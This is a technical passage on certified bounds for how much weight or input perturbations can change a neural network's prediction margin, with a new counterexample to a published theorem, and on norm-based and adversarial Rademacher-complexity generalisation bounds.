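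Most networks are less fragile than this, since weights of opposite sign partly cancel and some neurons are off. The method of Weng and colleagues accounts for both by bounding each ReLU above and below by a line, as the linear relaxations for input changes do. Suppose two hidden neurons have weighted sums of 3 and −3, the input has an L1 norm of 2, and $w_y-w_j$ is again (2, 2). With ε = 0.01, each sum changes by at most 0.02. The second neuron stays off, so the margin can change by at most 0.04, while the bound from Theorem 1 is 0.08.

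This more precise method has no simple formula for the largest safe ε, so it finds the value by repeated bisection. It also bounds each logit separately, so it does not account for changes the two logits share. Tsai and colleagues preferred a short formula because they also wanted to train networks with it and to bound Rademacher complexity, which they do in Theorem 4.

### Changing the last layer

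If the last layer itself changes, the worst case lowers every weight in the correct class's row by ε and raises every weight in the competitor's row by ε. The activations are never negative, so both shifts count in full:

$$|\hat m_{yj}(x)-m_{yj}(x)|\le 2\varepsilon\,\|z^{L-1}\|_1.$$

This bound is exact for every network, because the change just described attains it. If the activations sum to 2, a margin of 0.5 stays positive under any change of less than 0.125 per weight, and some change of exactly 0.125 produces a tie. The same bound applies to every competing class, so the smallest margin alone determines how much the weights can change before a tie is possible.

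### Changing every layer

When all layers change, each layer adds an error of its own to the one arriving from earlier layers. The size of the new error depends on activations that the earlier changes have already altered. Theorem 2 of Tsai and colleagues bounds the total shift in the margin by

$$\|w_y-w_j\|_1\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\varepsilon_k\,\|z^{(k-1)*}\|_1\prod_{l=k+1}^{L-1}R_l\;+\;2\varepsilon_L\,\|z^{(L-1)*}\|_1.$$

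Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the limit for layer k and $z^{0*}$ is the input. The other starred activations should have the largest L1 norm that any allowed change can produce. The theorem computes them by raising every weight by its full allowance, except that in the first layer it lowers the weights attached to negative inputs. Theorem 3 is the same result for a chosen set of layers. (The paper's definition of the layer error has column sums where its proof has row sums. The formula above follows the proof.)

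Raising every weight maximises the activations of the first layer, but it may not maximise those of the second, because a larger activation multiplied by a negative weight reduces the next neuron's input. The theorem is correct for networks with two layers and for deeper ones whose middle layers have no negative weights, but it can fail for other networks.

The following counterexample is new. It uses a three-layer ReLU network with input x = 1 and ε = 0.1 in every layer. The first layer has two neurons with weights $W^1=(1,1)$, the second has one neuron with weights $W^2=(1,-1)$, and the last layer has two equal rows. The second-layer activation is 1 − 1 = 0, so both logits are 0, and so is the margin.

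Now change the first-layer weights to (1.1, 0.9) and the second-layer weights to (1.1, −0.9). The second-layer activation becomes

$$1.1\times1.1-0.9\times0.9=0.40.$$

Raising one row of the last layer by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 makes them differ by 0.2. The margin is then 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08.

The printed bound is calculated with every weight raised. The first-layer weights become (1.1, 1.1), the second-layer weights become (1.1, −0.9), and the activation is 1.21 − 0.99 = 0.22. The original last-layer rows are equal, so every term of the bound except the last is zero. The last term is 2 × 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.044, only about half of the actual change.

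The error in Theorem 3 is more obvious when the second layer is fixed at (1, −1) and only the first and last layers change. Under the theorem, the activation is then 1.1 − 1.1 = 0, which implies that the margin cannot change. But first-layer weights of (1.1, 0.9) give an activation of 0.2 and a margin of 0.04.

The single-layer theorem and the last-layer bound are unaffected, because the activations entering the changed layer stay the same. Theorem 4 relies only on the single-layer result.

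### Repairing the bound

A simple fix is to compute the starred activations with each weight replaced by its absolute value plus ε and each input entry replaced by its absolute value. No allowed change to the weights can produce larger activations. In the example, the second-layer activation becomes 1.21 + 1.21 = 2.42, and the bound becomes 2 × 0.1 × 2.42 = 0.484, which is valid but six times the true worst case.

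A tighter bound requires no extra computation. After the first layer, all activations are zero or more, so a negative weight can never raise a neuron's sum. We can therefore bound the activations by adding ε to each weight and setting any negative results to zero. The activation is then at most 1.21, which halves the bound to 0.242.

For changes to several layers, Weng and colleagues track a lower and an upper limit for every activation. If an activation has midpoint μ and half-width r, and its weight is w before the change, the upper limit on its contribution to the next neuron is

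$$w\mu+|w|\,r+\varepsilon(\mu+r).$$

The first-layer activations in the example lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so μ = 1 and r = 0.1. The contributions are at most 1.21 and −0.79, which add up to 0.42. (In the paper's matching formula for the lower limit, the last term has a plus sign where the argument needs a minus.)

| Method | Limit on the second-layer activation | Limit on the margin change |
|---|---|---|
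| Theorem 2 as printed | 0.22 | 0.044 (false) |
| True worst case | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| Intervals, as in Weng and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.084 |
| Weights plus ε, with negative results set to zero | 1.21 | 0.242 |
| Absolute weights plus ε | 2.42 | 0.484 |

Every row uses the same last step, which multiplies the activation by 2ε. The intervals do well here because they keep the negative weight and a lower bound on the activation it multiplies, so they preserve most of the cancellation.

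### Changing the input and the weights together

A network's inputs and weights can both change at once. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) report in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* that networks trained to withstand input changes were still vulnerable to weight changes, sometimes more so than ordinary networks. They therefore bound the combined effect of both changes on the margin.

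Let each input entry change by at most $\varepsilon_x$ and each weight in layer N by at most ε, where N is again not the last layer. First change the weights while the input stays fixed, which shifts the margin by at most the amount in Theorem 1. Then move the input through the altered network. The input error grows by the row sums of the layers it passes through, but layer N now has a row sum of up to $R_N+d_N\varepsilon$, where $d_N$ is the number of values entering each of its neurons. The total shift is at most

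$$\|w_y-w_j\|_1\prod_{k=N+1}^{L-1}R_k\left[\varepsilon\|z^{N-1}\|_1+\varepsilon_x\,(R_N+d_N\varepsilon)\prod_{k=1}^{N-1}R_k\right].$$

The example with a weight shift of 0.24 can be extended by making the changed layer the second of four and setting $\varepsilon_x$ to 0.01. If the largest row sum is 1 in the first layer and 2 in the second, and five values enter each second-layer neuron, the bound is 12 × (0.02 + 0.01 × 2.05) = 0.486, so a margin of 0.5 still survives. Each kind of change alone would account for 0.24, and their interaction adds the remaining 0.006. The interaction matters much more in wide layers. For an image of 784 pixels, changing the first layer's weights by 0.01 can add 7.84 to its row sum.

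If the last layer changes instead, the bound of Tsai and colleagues relies on the activation function not increasing the L1 norm. ReLU meets this condition, but the sigmoid, which the paper also allows, does not, because it maps 0 to 0.5.

Their version for all layers again computes the altered activations by raising every weight. When the input is fixed, this version reduces to Theorem 2, so the same counterexample applies. Either repair above also fixes this version.

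### The smallest change that flips a prediction

One can also ask how large a weight change must be before the predicted class changes. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, give a lower bound that has the same form as the √2 rule for inputs. Put all the weights into one long vector θ, and let $L_\theta$ be a Lipschitz constant of the logits as a function of θ, with the input held fixed. Any change Δθ that makes the network misclassify x must satisfy

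$$\|\Delta\theta\|_p\ge\frac{M(f(x),y)}{2^{1-1/p}\,L_\theta}.$$

The proof is also much the same. The theorem covers any architecture and any combination of layers, if one can find a valid $L_\theta$.

If only the last layer changes, and we measure both the weight change and the logit change by their largest entries, $L_\theta$ is $\|z^{L-1}\|_1$. The factor in front is 2, which gives exactly the last-layer bound above. For an earlier layer, multiplying row sums gives a valid constant, but the result is never better than Theorem 1, because it contains twice the last layer's largest row sum where Theorem 1 has $\|w_y-w_j\|_1$. If the last layer's rows are (10, 1) and (10, −1), these quantities are 22 and 2.

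If several layers change together, the logits involve products of weights, and in general no finite $L_\theta$ holds for all possible weights. Using the slope at the current weights instead can overstate the safe distance. Suppose the correct logit is fixed at 9 and the competitor's is $w_1w_2$, with both weights at 1. The margin is 8 and the slope has length √2, so the formula with p = 2 gives a distance of 8/(√2 · √2) = 4. But raising both weights to 3 produces a tie at a distance of only 2.8. A valid certificate must use the steepest slope in the whole region, as with local constants for inputs. Within distance R of the starting weights, that slope is √2 + R, which gives a largest certifiable radius of about 1.8.

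The choice of norm matters as much for weights as for inputs. Suppose the last layer has ten rows of 32 weights, all 32 activations are 0.5, and the smallest margin is 0.5. Rounding that moves every weight by up to 0.01 shifts a margin by at most 2 × 0.01 × 16 = 0.32, so the prediction cannot change. The Euclidean version does not certify this rounding, because it covers only changes with a total length below 0.125, and rounding all 320 weights can reach 0.18. It does certify a change of 0.1 to a single weight, which the entrywise version cannot, because a limit of 0.1 per weight allows a margin to shift by 3.2.

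Evans and Tanner call Theorems 2 and 3 of the earlier paper "pessimistic", while Tsai and colleagues call their own analysis "tight". The single-layer bound can be either, depending on the network. "Pessimistic" fairly describes Theorem 2 after the repair with absolute values, but as printed, the theorem can also be too optimistic, which is worse in a certificate.

### When the new weights are known

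Bounds based on the size of the weight change can also count changes that have no effect. If we multiply all the weights into a ReLU neuron by 10 and divide all the weights out of it by 10, the network computes the same function, but its weights may have moved a long way. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing paths instead of single weights. In a simple layered network without biases, a path runs from an input to an output through one neuron per layer, and its value is the product of the weights along it, which stays the same when a neuron is rescaled.

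Let Φ(θ) be the list of all path values. If no weight switches between positive and negative, then

$$\|f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta'}(x)\|_1\le\max(\|x\|_\infty,1)\,\|\Phi(\theta)-\Phi(\theta')\|_1,$$

where $\|x\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of x. A margin greater than the right-hand side survives the change from θ to θ′, because the gap between two logits cannot shrink by more than the sum of their absolute changes. Gonon and colleagues also prove that every architecture they cover has some weights and some input for which the two sides are equal.

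The counterexample to Theorem 2 is such a case. If both last-layer weights start at 1, the four path values change by 0.331, 0.109, 0.089 and 0.271, or 0.80 in total. The logits rise from 0 to 0.44 and 0.36, also a total change of 0.80. The margin changes by only 0.08 because both logits rise. Merging the subtraction of the logits into the last layer before listing the paths lowers the bound to about 0.40.

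This theorem compares two known sets of weights, so it doesn't cover every change within ε. For a single input, it is simpler to run the new network and look at the prediction, but with the path bound, one number covers every input whose entries lie between −1 and 1.

A large network has an enormous number of paths, but nobody has to list them if every weight moves towards zero without crossing it. This happens when engineers round weights towards zero or prune the network, which sets some weights to zero. The distance between the two lists is then the difference between their L1 norms, and each norm can be computed in one pass through the network. Gonon and colleagues timed their norm calculation at 15 milliseconds for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. Their theorem also covers max-pooling and skip connections, but not the attention layers of transformers.

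## Proofs about a class of networks: margins, weight norms and Rademacher complexity

A certificate covers one network with known weights, but a bound on the error rate for new data has to cover every network that training could have produced. The margin bound from the first section accounts for this with the term $\frac2\gamma\mathcal R_S(M_F)$, where $M_F$ is the class of smallest-margin functions. Limiting the size of the weights limits this term.

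### Linear functions

Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The margin is y(w·x), where w is the difference between the two rows of the weight matrix. Suppose that w has Euclidean length at most B and every input has length at most R. For any given coin flips, the best match is the w of length B that points in the direction of $\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i$, so

$$\mathcal R_S(M_F)=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_iy_ix_i\Big\|.$$

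The labels make no difference, because a fair coin flip times ±1 is still a fair coin flip. When one squares the length of the sum, the products of different examples average to zero, which leaves the sum of the $\|x_i\|^2$, at most $nR^2$. An average length is never more than the square root of the average squared length, and therefore

$$\mathcal R_S(M_F)\le\frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

The sum behaves like a random walk, in which n steps of length R with random signs typically end about R√n from the start rather than nR. The result does not depend on the number of input entries. In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) use this case as the standard that a good bound for deep networks should match.

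The factor 1/γ for the ramp loss comes from the lemma about slopes in the first section. It is known as the contraction lemma, and Golowich and colleagues take it from a book by Ledoux and Talagrand. The proof deals with one example at a time. Fix every coin flip except the first, and let A(f) be the total from the other examples. Averaging over the two outcomes of the first flip gives half of

$$\sup_{f,g}\Big[A(f)+A(g)+\phi_\gamma(m_1(f))-\phi_\gamma(m_1(g))\Big],$$

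where $m_1$ is the margin on the first example. The ramp loss has slope at most 1/γ, so the last two terms come to at most $|m_1(f)-m_1(g)|/\gamma$. Swapping f and g leaves A(f) + A(g) unchanged, so one can always order the pair to make $m_1(f)-m_1(g)$ positive and drop the absolute value. That leaves the original expression with $m_1/\gamma$ in place of the ramp loss. Repeating the step for every example bounds the complexity of the losses by BR/(γ√n).

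With B = 10, R = 1, n = 10,000 and γ = 1, this is 0.1, and the complexity term in the bound is twice that, or 0.2. The confidence term adds 0.04 at δ = 0.05. If the average ramp loss on the training set is 0.05, the error rate on new data is therefore at most 0.29. Halving γ doubles the complexity term to 0.4, halving B reduces it to 0.1, and multiplying both γ and B by 10 leaves it unchanged.

### What penalties do to the bound

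Training often minimises an average loss plus a penalty. Penalising large weights and penalising small margins can both lower the bound, but in different ways.

Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's softmax probability, and the penalty is μ‖w‖. If all the weights are zero, every class has the same probability, so the loss is ln K and the penalty is zero. Cross-entropy is never negative. Any solution that scores no worse than zero weights must therefore satisfy

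$$\|w\|\le\frac{\ln K}{\mu}.$$

With ten classes and μ = 0.01, the limit is ln(10)/0.01, or about 230. The more common penalty μ‖w‖², called weight decay, gives the square root of that, about 15.

A weight penalty thus shrinks the class of functions the optimiser can return. Neither ln K nor μ depends on the training examples, so we can compute the limit before training and use it as B. For the two-class classifier above, weight decay with μ = 0.01 limits the norm to √(ln 2/0.01) ≈ 8.3, which makes the complexity term 0.17 at γ = 1. With the same μ, the unsquared penalty allows a norm of 69, which raises the term to 1.4 and makes the bound vacuous.

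The norm of the trained weights is often much smaller than the limit B. To take advantage of this, one can apply the bound for B = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, give each value a share of δ, and then use the first value above the measured norm. The measured norm itself can't serve as B, because it depends on the data. Covering all these values adds only a little to the confidence term.

If we replace the weight penalty with a penalty on small margins, such as the average amount by which the smallest margin falls short of 1, nothing limits the weights. When w classifies all the training examples correctly, multiplying it by larger and larger numbers increases the margins until the penalty reaches zero, where it stays. Every norm is still possible, so the class is as large as before, and so is its Rademacher complexity.

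A margin penalty can change which function training selects. A function with larger margins allows a larger γ at the same margin error, but this lowers the complexity term only if the margins grow by a larger factor than the norms. With B = 10, raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the term from 0.2 to 0.1. If the larger margins require a norm of 20, the term remains 0.2.

Cross-entropy has the same weakness. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that minimising it drives the norm towards infinity. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) stresses that a margin bound is valid only if it takes the norms into account, since rescaling enlarges margins without correcting any mistakes. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes training as a search for a good trade-off between weight complexity and margin.

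### More than two classes

The smallest margin among K classes depends on K logits, but for any K it can change by at most twice the largest change in any logit, as in the rule for input changes. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) therefore use a Lipschitz constant of 2/γ for the ramp loss in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*.

The contraction lemma above handles one number per example, not K. A common extension flips a separate coin for every logit of every example. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, define complexity in this way. Consider a linear classifier whose weight matrix has a Frobenius norm of at most B, where the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There are now nK coins, and the same calculation gives

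$$BR\sqrt{\frac Kn}.$$

For 1,000 classes, the extra factor of √K is about 32. Bartlett and colleagues report that earlier work mostly accepted this factor for this reason. Their proof avoids it by approximating the whole vector of logits at once. For linear classifiers, the best bound that Ledent and colleagues cite is BR/√n, up to logarithms. The number of classes can still matter through B, because B = b√K if all K rows of the matrix have length b.

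Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, compare the normalised margins of sine and ReLU networks that fit the same data. The task is to add several numbers and give the remainder after division by p, so there are p classes. Huang and Li prove margin bounds for two-layer networks, and these bounds do not depend on the number of hidden neurons. Some sine networks solve the task with a margin that stays large relative to their norms, so about p² examples, up to constants and logarithms, are enough for a useful bound. For ReLU networks, the normalised margins of the best known solutions shrink exponentially as the number of summands grows, so the bounds are much weaker.

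### The spectral margin bound

Bartlett and colleagues proved the best-known margin bound for deep networks in 2017. Let $\|\cdot\|_\sigma$ be the spectral norm, let $\|A^\top\|_{2,1}$ be the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of A, and let $\rho_i$ be the Lipschitz constant of the activation function after layer i, which is 1 for ReLU. Choose reference matrices $M^1,\dots,M^L$ before seeing the data. The spectral complexity of the network is

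$$\kappa=\left(\prod_{i=1}^L\rho_i\|W^i\|_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^L\left(\frac{\|(W^i-M^i)^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W^i\|_\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

If the activation functions map zero to zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{wrong class}]\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\{M(f(x_i),y_i)\le\gamma\}+\tilde O\left(\frac{\|X\|\,\kappa}{\gamma n}\ln h+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\right).$$

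Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared input lengths, h is the largest number of values entering or leaving any layer, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Since ‖X‖ is at most R√n, the main term is at most κR/(γ√n) apart from logarithms. This is the linear bound with κ in place of B.

The product in κ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If the reference matrices are zero, rescaling the last layer changes κ and the margins by the same factor.

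The sum in κ measures how far the weights are from the reference matrices, relative to their spectral norms. With a reference of zero, a layer's ratio is the sum of its row lengths divided by its spectral norm. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (−4, 5) from the first section, this is 9.4/6.7, or about 1.4. The ratio is never below 1, and it reaches h for an h × h matrix that preserves lengths. If all L layers have the same ratio r, the whole second factor is $L^{3/2}r$, which is how depth enters the bound.

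The zero matrix is a reasonable reference for AlexNet. For a ResNet, whose layers add a correction to their input, Bartlett and colleagues recommend the identity matrix. Ledent and colleagues note that one can also use the weights from before training, which improves the bound if training changes only a few of them.

The proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite list, called a cover. Every network in the class must agree with some network on the list to within ε on the training inputs. The Rademacher complexity of a list of N functions with values between 0 and 1 is at most $\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$, so the aim is to keep $\ln N$ small.

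For one layer, let a be the limit on the sum of row lengths of the weights minus their reference, and b the overall size of the data entering the layer. One can write the layer's output, after subtracting the reference's contribution, as a weighted average of very simple matrices, each of which copies one input feature to one output with a plus or minus sign. With d inputs and m outputs, there are 2dm of these. Now draw k of them at random, according to their weights, and take the plain average. The expected squared error is at most a²b²/k, so about a²b²/ε² draws are enough for some average to come within ε. There are at most $(2dm)^k$ possible draws, and the logarithm of the cover's length is therefore about

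$$\frac{a^2b^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln(2dm).$$

For the whole network, the logarithms of the layers' covers add up, and later layers magnify each layer's error by at most the product of their spectral norms. The total error of ε has to be shared among the layers. If an error of $\epsilon_i$ from layer i adds $c_i^2/\epsilon_i^2$ to the total logarithm, the best split makes $\epsilon_i$ proportional to $c_i^{2/3}$ and gives

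$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\sum_ic_i^{2/3}\Big)^3.$$

The unusual exponents in κ come from this step. Applying the ramp loss to the margin multiplies errors by at most 2/γ, and a standard integral over ε turns the cover into a bound on Rademacher complexity. The last step applies the result to a grid of norms and values of γ, so that it holds for whatever values the trained network has.

The hidden constants are large. Before the grid step, the main term in the appendix of Bartlett and colleagues is

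$$72\,\ln(2h)\,\ln(n)\,\frac{\kappa R}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

With h = 100, κ = 10 and the other values from the linear example, this is about 350, compared with 0.2 for the linear bound. It would take about 7.5 billion examples to bring it below 1.

Some dependence on the product of spectral norms is unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if this product can be as large as r, the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks with one output is at least a constant times r‖X‖/n. (The paper omits the division by n, but without it the lower bound would exceed the largest possible output for large n.) Their bound does not include the second factor of κ, so it does not show how much of that factor is necessary.

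### How the bounds depend on depth

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, had earlier bounded the complexity by peeling off one layer at a time. Each layer with Frobenius norm $\|W^i\|_F$ multiplies the complexity by at most $2\|W^i\|_F$, and the last layer avoids the 2. The result for L layers is

$$2^{L-1}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\|W^i\|_F\Big)\frac R{\sqrt n}.$$

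The factor of 2 comes from a version of the contraction lemma for lengths of vectors, and Golowich and colleagues note that it is generally unavoidable. They reduced its effect by peeling inside an exponential:

$$n\,\mathcal R_S(F)\le\frac1\lambda\ln\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{f\in F}\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_i\sigma_if(x_i)\Big).$$

Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but the logarithm turns the product of L such factors into L ln 2. With the best choice of λ, the depth factor grows only as √L. For ten layers, it falls from 512 to about 4.7.

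*On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) improves this further by peeling off blocks of layers and using the spectral norm as well as the Frobenius norm. The depth factor then stays bounded unless nearly all the early layers are close to rank 1, meaning their rows are almost multiples of each other.

Two extreme networks with ten layers show how much the choice of norm matters. In the first, every weight matrix has a single non-zero row of length 1. In the second, the first nine weight matrices are 100 × 100 and preserve lengths, and the last is a single row of length 1. Every weight matrix in both networks has a spectral norm of 1, but the nine square matrices in the second each have a Frobenius norm of 10. The table gives the factor that multiplies R/√n in each bound.

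| Bound | Single-row matrices | Length-preserving matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 512 | 510 billion |
| Golowich and colleagues | 4.7 | 4.7 billion |
| Sellke | 16 | 5.6 billion |
| Bartlett and colleagues, without constants and logarithms | 32 | 2,700 |

Bounds based on Frobenius norms can be better when the matrices have low rank and far worse when they don't. Sellke's bound is larger than that of Golowich and colleagues here because of its constants, but it would be the smaller of the two if the second network had 15 or more layers.

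Golowich and colleagues prove that limiting spectral norms alone cannot remove the dependence on network size, since the complexity of such networks can grow with the square root of the width, even at small depths. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) shows that adding a limit on the first layer's Frobenius norm is enough to remove this dependence. However, for the simpler class on which that proof builds, the number of examples needed is exponential in (B/ε)², where B is the norm limit and ε is the desired accuracy.

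Weight decay limits the product of Frobenius norms, but the limit becomes very weak with depth. With ten classes and μ = 0.01, the squares of all the weights in the network add up to at most 230. Neyshabur and colleagues use the fact that a product is largest when its factors are equal, which gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^L\|W^i\|_F\le\left(\frac{230}L\right)^{L/2}.$$

This is about 15 for one layer, 670 for three and 6.5 million for ten. They also prove that exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable if one limits only the overall size of the weights.

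Limiting the Euclidean length of each neuron's incoming weights is weaker still. Suppose 100 neurons in one layer all have the same activation, and a neuron in the next layer gives each of them a weight of 0.1. Its weights have a length of 1 but sum to 10, so the signal grows tenfold. With more identical neurons, it could grow by any factor. A limit on the sum of the absolute weights prevents this, and Neyshabur and colleagues show that it controls the complexity at any width.

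### Tighter bounds from 2025 and 2026

Ledent and colleagues describe the older norm bounds as largely vacuous. Their own bound takes advantage of weight matrices that are close to low rank. It uses the singular values of a matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. The largest is the spectral norm, and the number of non-zero ones is the rank. For an exponent p between 0 and 2, they measure each matrix by

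$$\sum_i\sigma_i^p,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is now a singular value, not a coin flip. When p is close to 0, this is close to the rank.

The number of examples needed grows with the square of the product of spectral norms in the older bounds, and with that product raised to the power 2p/(p + 2) in the new one. If the product is 1,000 and p is 0.5, its contribution falls from a million to about 16, but the new bound depends more heavily on width. At p = 0, the number of examples needed is about the width times the rank times the square of the depth, and the norms appear only in logarithms. One can choose p separately for each layer after training.

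Weight decay can itself favour low rank. If a network with L layers has no activation functions, it computes a single matrix A. Ledent and colleagues cite a theorem that the smallest total of squared weights that can produce A, provided the hidden layers are wide enough, is

$$L\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}.$$

With 20 layers, the exponent is 0.1, so a singular value of 1,000 counts as 2.0 and one of 0.001 counts as 0.5. The penalty therefore depends mostly on how many singular values are non-zero, and much less on their size. Similar results hold under specific conditions for networks with activation functions.

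Lei and Xie study networks with one hidden layer and bound their complexity by how far training moves the weights. In their bound, each hidden neuron contributes the distance its incoming weights have moved, multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights. A neuron whose incoming weights barely move adds little, even if those weights are large. The explicit width factor is only logarithmic, and they prove a lower bound that matches their result up to a constant. They also report values of the bound below 1 for networks with far more weights than training examples. However, the bound also includes a term for how strongly the hidden layer responded to the data before training. This term grows with the square root of the width if the initial weights keep the same scale as the network gets wider.

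Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each trained network its own complexity instead of using one value for the whole class. In simplified form, their bound on the generalisation gap is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^L(d_l+d_{l-1})\,r_l},$$

where $d_l$ is the width of layer l and $r_l$ is the number of directions that the data entering the layer effectively occupy. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs but the data occupy only 20 directions, it contributes 40,000, compared with a million weights. Li and Xu prove that this approach can be exponentially tighter than a typical bound based on spectral norms. But their unconditional theorem depends on the unknown distribution of the data as well as on the training sample. The version that needs only the training sample assumes that new data have little weight in directions the sample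 hardly uses, and how to verify this remains an open problem.

According to *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026), rank limits also improve bounds for transformers. They remove a factor that grows exponentially with the number of layers $L$ and reduce the remaining dependence on depth from $L^{3/2}$ to $\sqrt{L}$ (from 64 to 4 for 16 layers). By contrast, *Operator-Based Generalization Bound for Deep Learning* (2025) bounds Rademacher complexity for matrices with a limited norm and a determinant above a set minimum, which excludes any layer that collapses some of its input directions. Its results therefore do not cover the low-rank networks for which the other new bounds work best.

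Norm limits still allow many networks that gradient descent would never find. One way to exclude them is to make the class depend on the training algorithm and the data, as Sachs and colleagues did in a 2023 paper. *Learning in the Right Directions* (2026) cites that paper in developing its own version of Rademacher complexity adjusted for the algorithm.

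## Rademacher complexity under worst-case changes to inputs or weights

The bounds so far limit the error on new, unattacked data. The gap between training and test performance can be much wider under attack. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a CIFAR-10 classifier that Madry and colleagues trained on attacked images. It reached about 96% accuracy on attacked training images but only 47% on attacked test images.

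The standard bound extends to this setting without a new proof. Replace the loss ℓ with the adversarial loss, the largest value of ℓ when the adversary may change each input entry by up to ε:

$$\tilde\ell(f(x),y)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y).$$

For weight perturbation, we take the maximum over the allowed weights instead. The adversarial loss still lies between 0 and 1, so the same bound holds with this loss replacing ℓ in both risks and in the complexity term. The Rademacher complexity of the adversarial losses, $\mathcal R_S(\tilde\ell_F)$, is called the adversarial Rademacher complexity. It is easy to bound for linear classifiers but much harder to bound for deep networks.

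### Linear classifiers

With two classes, the margin is y(w·x). The adversary does most damage by moving every input entry by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, so entry k costs $\varepsilon|w_k|$ and

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}y(w\cdot x')=y(w\cdot x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

In the one-layer classifier from the first section, the two rows differ by (7, −5), which has an L1 norm of 12. Changing each input entry by 0.1 can therefore cut the margin at (1, 1) from 2 to 0.8.

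The drop is the same for every example. For given coin flips, the best match is now

$$\frac1n\sup_w\Big[\sum_i\sigma_iy_i(w\cdot x_i)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\sum_i\sigma_i\Big].$$

The first sum alone gives the ordinary complexity. The second lets the class lower all the margins at once, which improves the match only when minus signs outnumber plus signs. The sum of n coin flips has an average absolute value of at most √n, and half of that average comes from outcomes with more minus signs. If $B_1$ is the largest L1 norm in the class, the attack therefore adds at most

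$$\frac{\varepsilon B_1}{2\sqrt n}.$$

*Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2019) has this constant. Yin and colleagues do not use the sign to reduce their extra term, so it is twice as large.

The dimension enters through $B_1$. If the weights have Euclidean length at most B, their L1 norm can be as large as B√d, which happens when all d weights have the same absolute value. The extra term is then of order εB√d/√n. If instead the L1 norm is at most B, the term is of order εB/√n, which does not depend on d.

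Yin and colleagues prove that the √d is unavoidable under a Euclidean limit. The adversarial complexity is never below the ordinary one, and never below a constant times εB√d/√n. (Their proof treats one expression as exact that can be too large when the coin flips are very uneven. Correcting it halves the constant but leaves the theorem intact.)

For an image of 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, ε√d is 2.8. With B = 1 and n = 10,000, the attack adds at most 0.014 to the complexity under a Euclidean limit on the weights and at most 0.0005 under an L1 limit. If the images have length 10, the ordinary complexity bound is 0.1, so even the larger addition is modest.

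This is because ε√d matters only relative to the length of the inputs. Doubling the number of pixels at the same brightness multiplies both by √2, so the ratio stays the same. A higher dimension hurts when the extra pixels do not add length. Yin and colleagues tested this case by resizing handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels while keeping each image's length fixed. At ε = 0.1, these sizes give ε√d values of 1.4, 2.8 and 5.6. Linear classifiers trained on 1,000 images had a larger robust generalisation gap at each increase in size. An L1 penalty reduced the gap for both linear classifiers and a four-layer network.

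An L1 limit can greatly reduce margins when the weights are spread over many inputs. A vector of 784 equal weights with Euclidean length 1 has an L1 norm of 28, so meeting an L1 limit of 1 shrinks the vector and all its margins by a factor of 28. The limit suits problems in which a few inputs carry most of the information.

The two papers appeared at about the same time and contain similar formulas, but Yin and colleagues take theirs as evidence that robust generalisation can be hard, while Khim and Loh conclude that attacks have "somewhat limited effects" on generalisation error. Much of the disagreement comes from notation, since Khim and Loh state their bound in terms of $B_1$, which can hide a factor of √d. But they are right that an attack often increases the complexity term less than the loss itself. If a weight vector has 784 equal entries and Euclidean length 1, an attack of 0.1 per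 pixel lowers every margin by 2.8. At γ = 1, that can raise an example's ramp loss from 0 to 1, while the complexity term in the bound rises by only 0.028.

Khim and Loh also show how adversarial training resembles a weight penalty. The hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin or zero if that is negative, becomes

$$\max\{0,\;1-y(w\cdot x)+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\}$$

under attack. An example with a margin above $1+\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ contributes nothing, and any other example adds up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The attack thus acts as an L1 penalty that weakens as more training examples gain a safe margin.

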